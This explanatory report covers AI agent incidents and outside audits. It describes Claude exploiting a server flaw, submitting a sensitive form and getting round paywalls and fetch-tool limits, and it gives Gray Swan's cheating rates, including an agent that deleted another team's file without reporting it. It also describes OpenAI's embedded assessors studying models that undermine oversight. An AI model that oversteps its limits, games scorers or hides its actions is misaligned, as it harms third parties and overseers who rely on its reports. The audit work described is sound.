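Anthropic published a further set of cases on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude doing four kinds of things it should not have done:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
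- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and that the behaviour was much less severe than the hacking incidents.

These cases came from evaluations and from Anthropic's own use of Claude, so they aren't a sample of customer use. But the websites were real, and the actions had consequences that the evaluations weren't designed to measure. An evaluator who scores only whether a model found the right data could record a success even if the model bypassed a payment page to get it.

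Three of the four kinds of action involve getting past a limit to finish a task. These three may reflect one standing tendency, similar to the recklessness that Anthropic found in the hacking incidents, or several habits with separate causes. A list of incidents isn't enough to determine which, partly because it leaves out the times Claude met a similar limit and stopped, which an auditor would need to calculate a rate.

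Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects other people's websites, but a simulated web could give models another clue that they are being tested.

### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents show a related tendency, cheating on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with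 five repetitions of each variant.

The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
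| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Models from the same developer also differ a lot, so knowing who developed a model is a poor substitute for testing it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers are less likely to have trained on them, and a low rate is better evidence than it would be on a public test.

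But each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so Gemini 4 Neon's 8% could come from occasional cheating in all of them or constant cheating in two. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled either scenario would encounter cheating much more often than 8% of the time.

How often a model cheats can depend heavily on the task. Fable 5.2's average cheating rate in Gray Swan's test is 4.1%, but it cheated in 34% of runs on the single task that peralice used, which was designed to tempt models. The two tests may count cheating differently, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the task's effect, but it is large enough that neither number should be used as a general measure of the model's honesty.

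### What outside auditors can examine

Gray Swan needs only to be able to run a model. Investigating why a model misbehaved requires more access. In July 2026, METR set out the questions an outside investigation of an incident should answer and the access it might need. Anthropic later agreed to let METR investigate the hacking incidents for at least eight weeks. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

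In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Such access mainly helps auditors discover what to ask for. For instance, an employee might mention a training run that behaved strangely, which an outsider with a fixed list of permitted documents would never hear about. METR's investigation, as Anthropic describes it, centres on transcripts and interviews, and employee-like access doesn't by itself mean that the auditors inspect weights or activations.

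OpenAI announced its own programme in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from four organisations will work inside the company. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026) that these staff will have access, as their tasks require, to unreleased models, versions saved during training, source code, training data and internal monitoring records.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main kind of evidence |
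|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, for odd behaviour that internal tests and monitors may have missed | Behaviour during training |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Behaviour and written reasoning |
| Goodfire | Computational signals inside models during training | Internal signals, presumably activations |
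| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Test records and written reasoning |

Only Goodfire's task is primarily to study a model's internals, and no one's task is to look for values in the weights themselves. Access to versions saved during training could support such work, since an auditor could subtract one version's weights from another's, but an auditor could also be given access to run those versions without handling the weights files. Goodfire's task also includes helping to improve the models, so it is partly a contributor to the work it assesses.

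The saved versions are useful even for auditors who study only behaviour, because a tendency that grows during training is better evidence of a standing disposition than a few bad answers from the finished model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether training gives models an incentive to undermine oversight, whether evaluations can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

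The nonprofit Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited written reasoning, some non-public evaluations, many transcripts from training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. The list doesn't include the models' weights or activations.

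Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from the report. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know whether it looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

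Critics say OpenAI gives its assessors less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have narrow tasks, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge.

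The Mythos 5 case supports Von Arx's objection about finding blind spots. Anthropic's audit failed because nobody had thought of a particular kind of test, and more time with the existing tests would not have helped. An assessor who can see only a selected set of evaluations may have trouble noticing what is missing.

Developers can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate the capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as the tools a model can use) and effects of their most capable models. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, so evaluating propensities means evaluating standing dispositions. The code gives little guidance on where to find evidence of these tendencies. Its example methods include benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and model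 organisms, and an evaluator could use all of them without examining a model's activations or weights.
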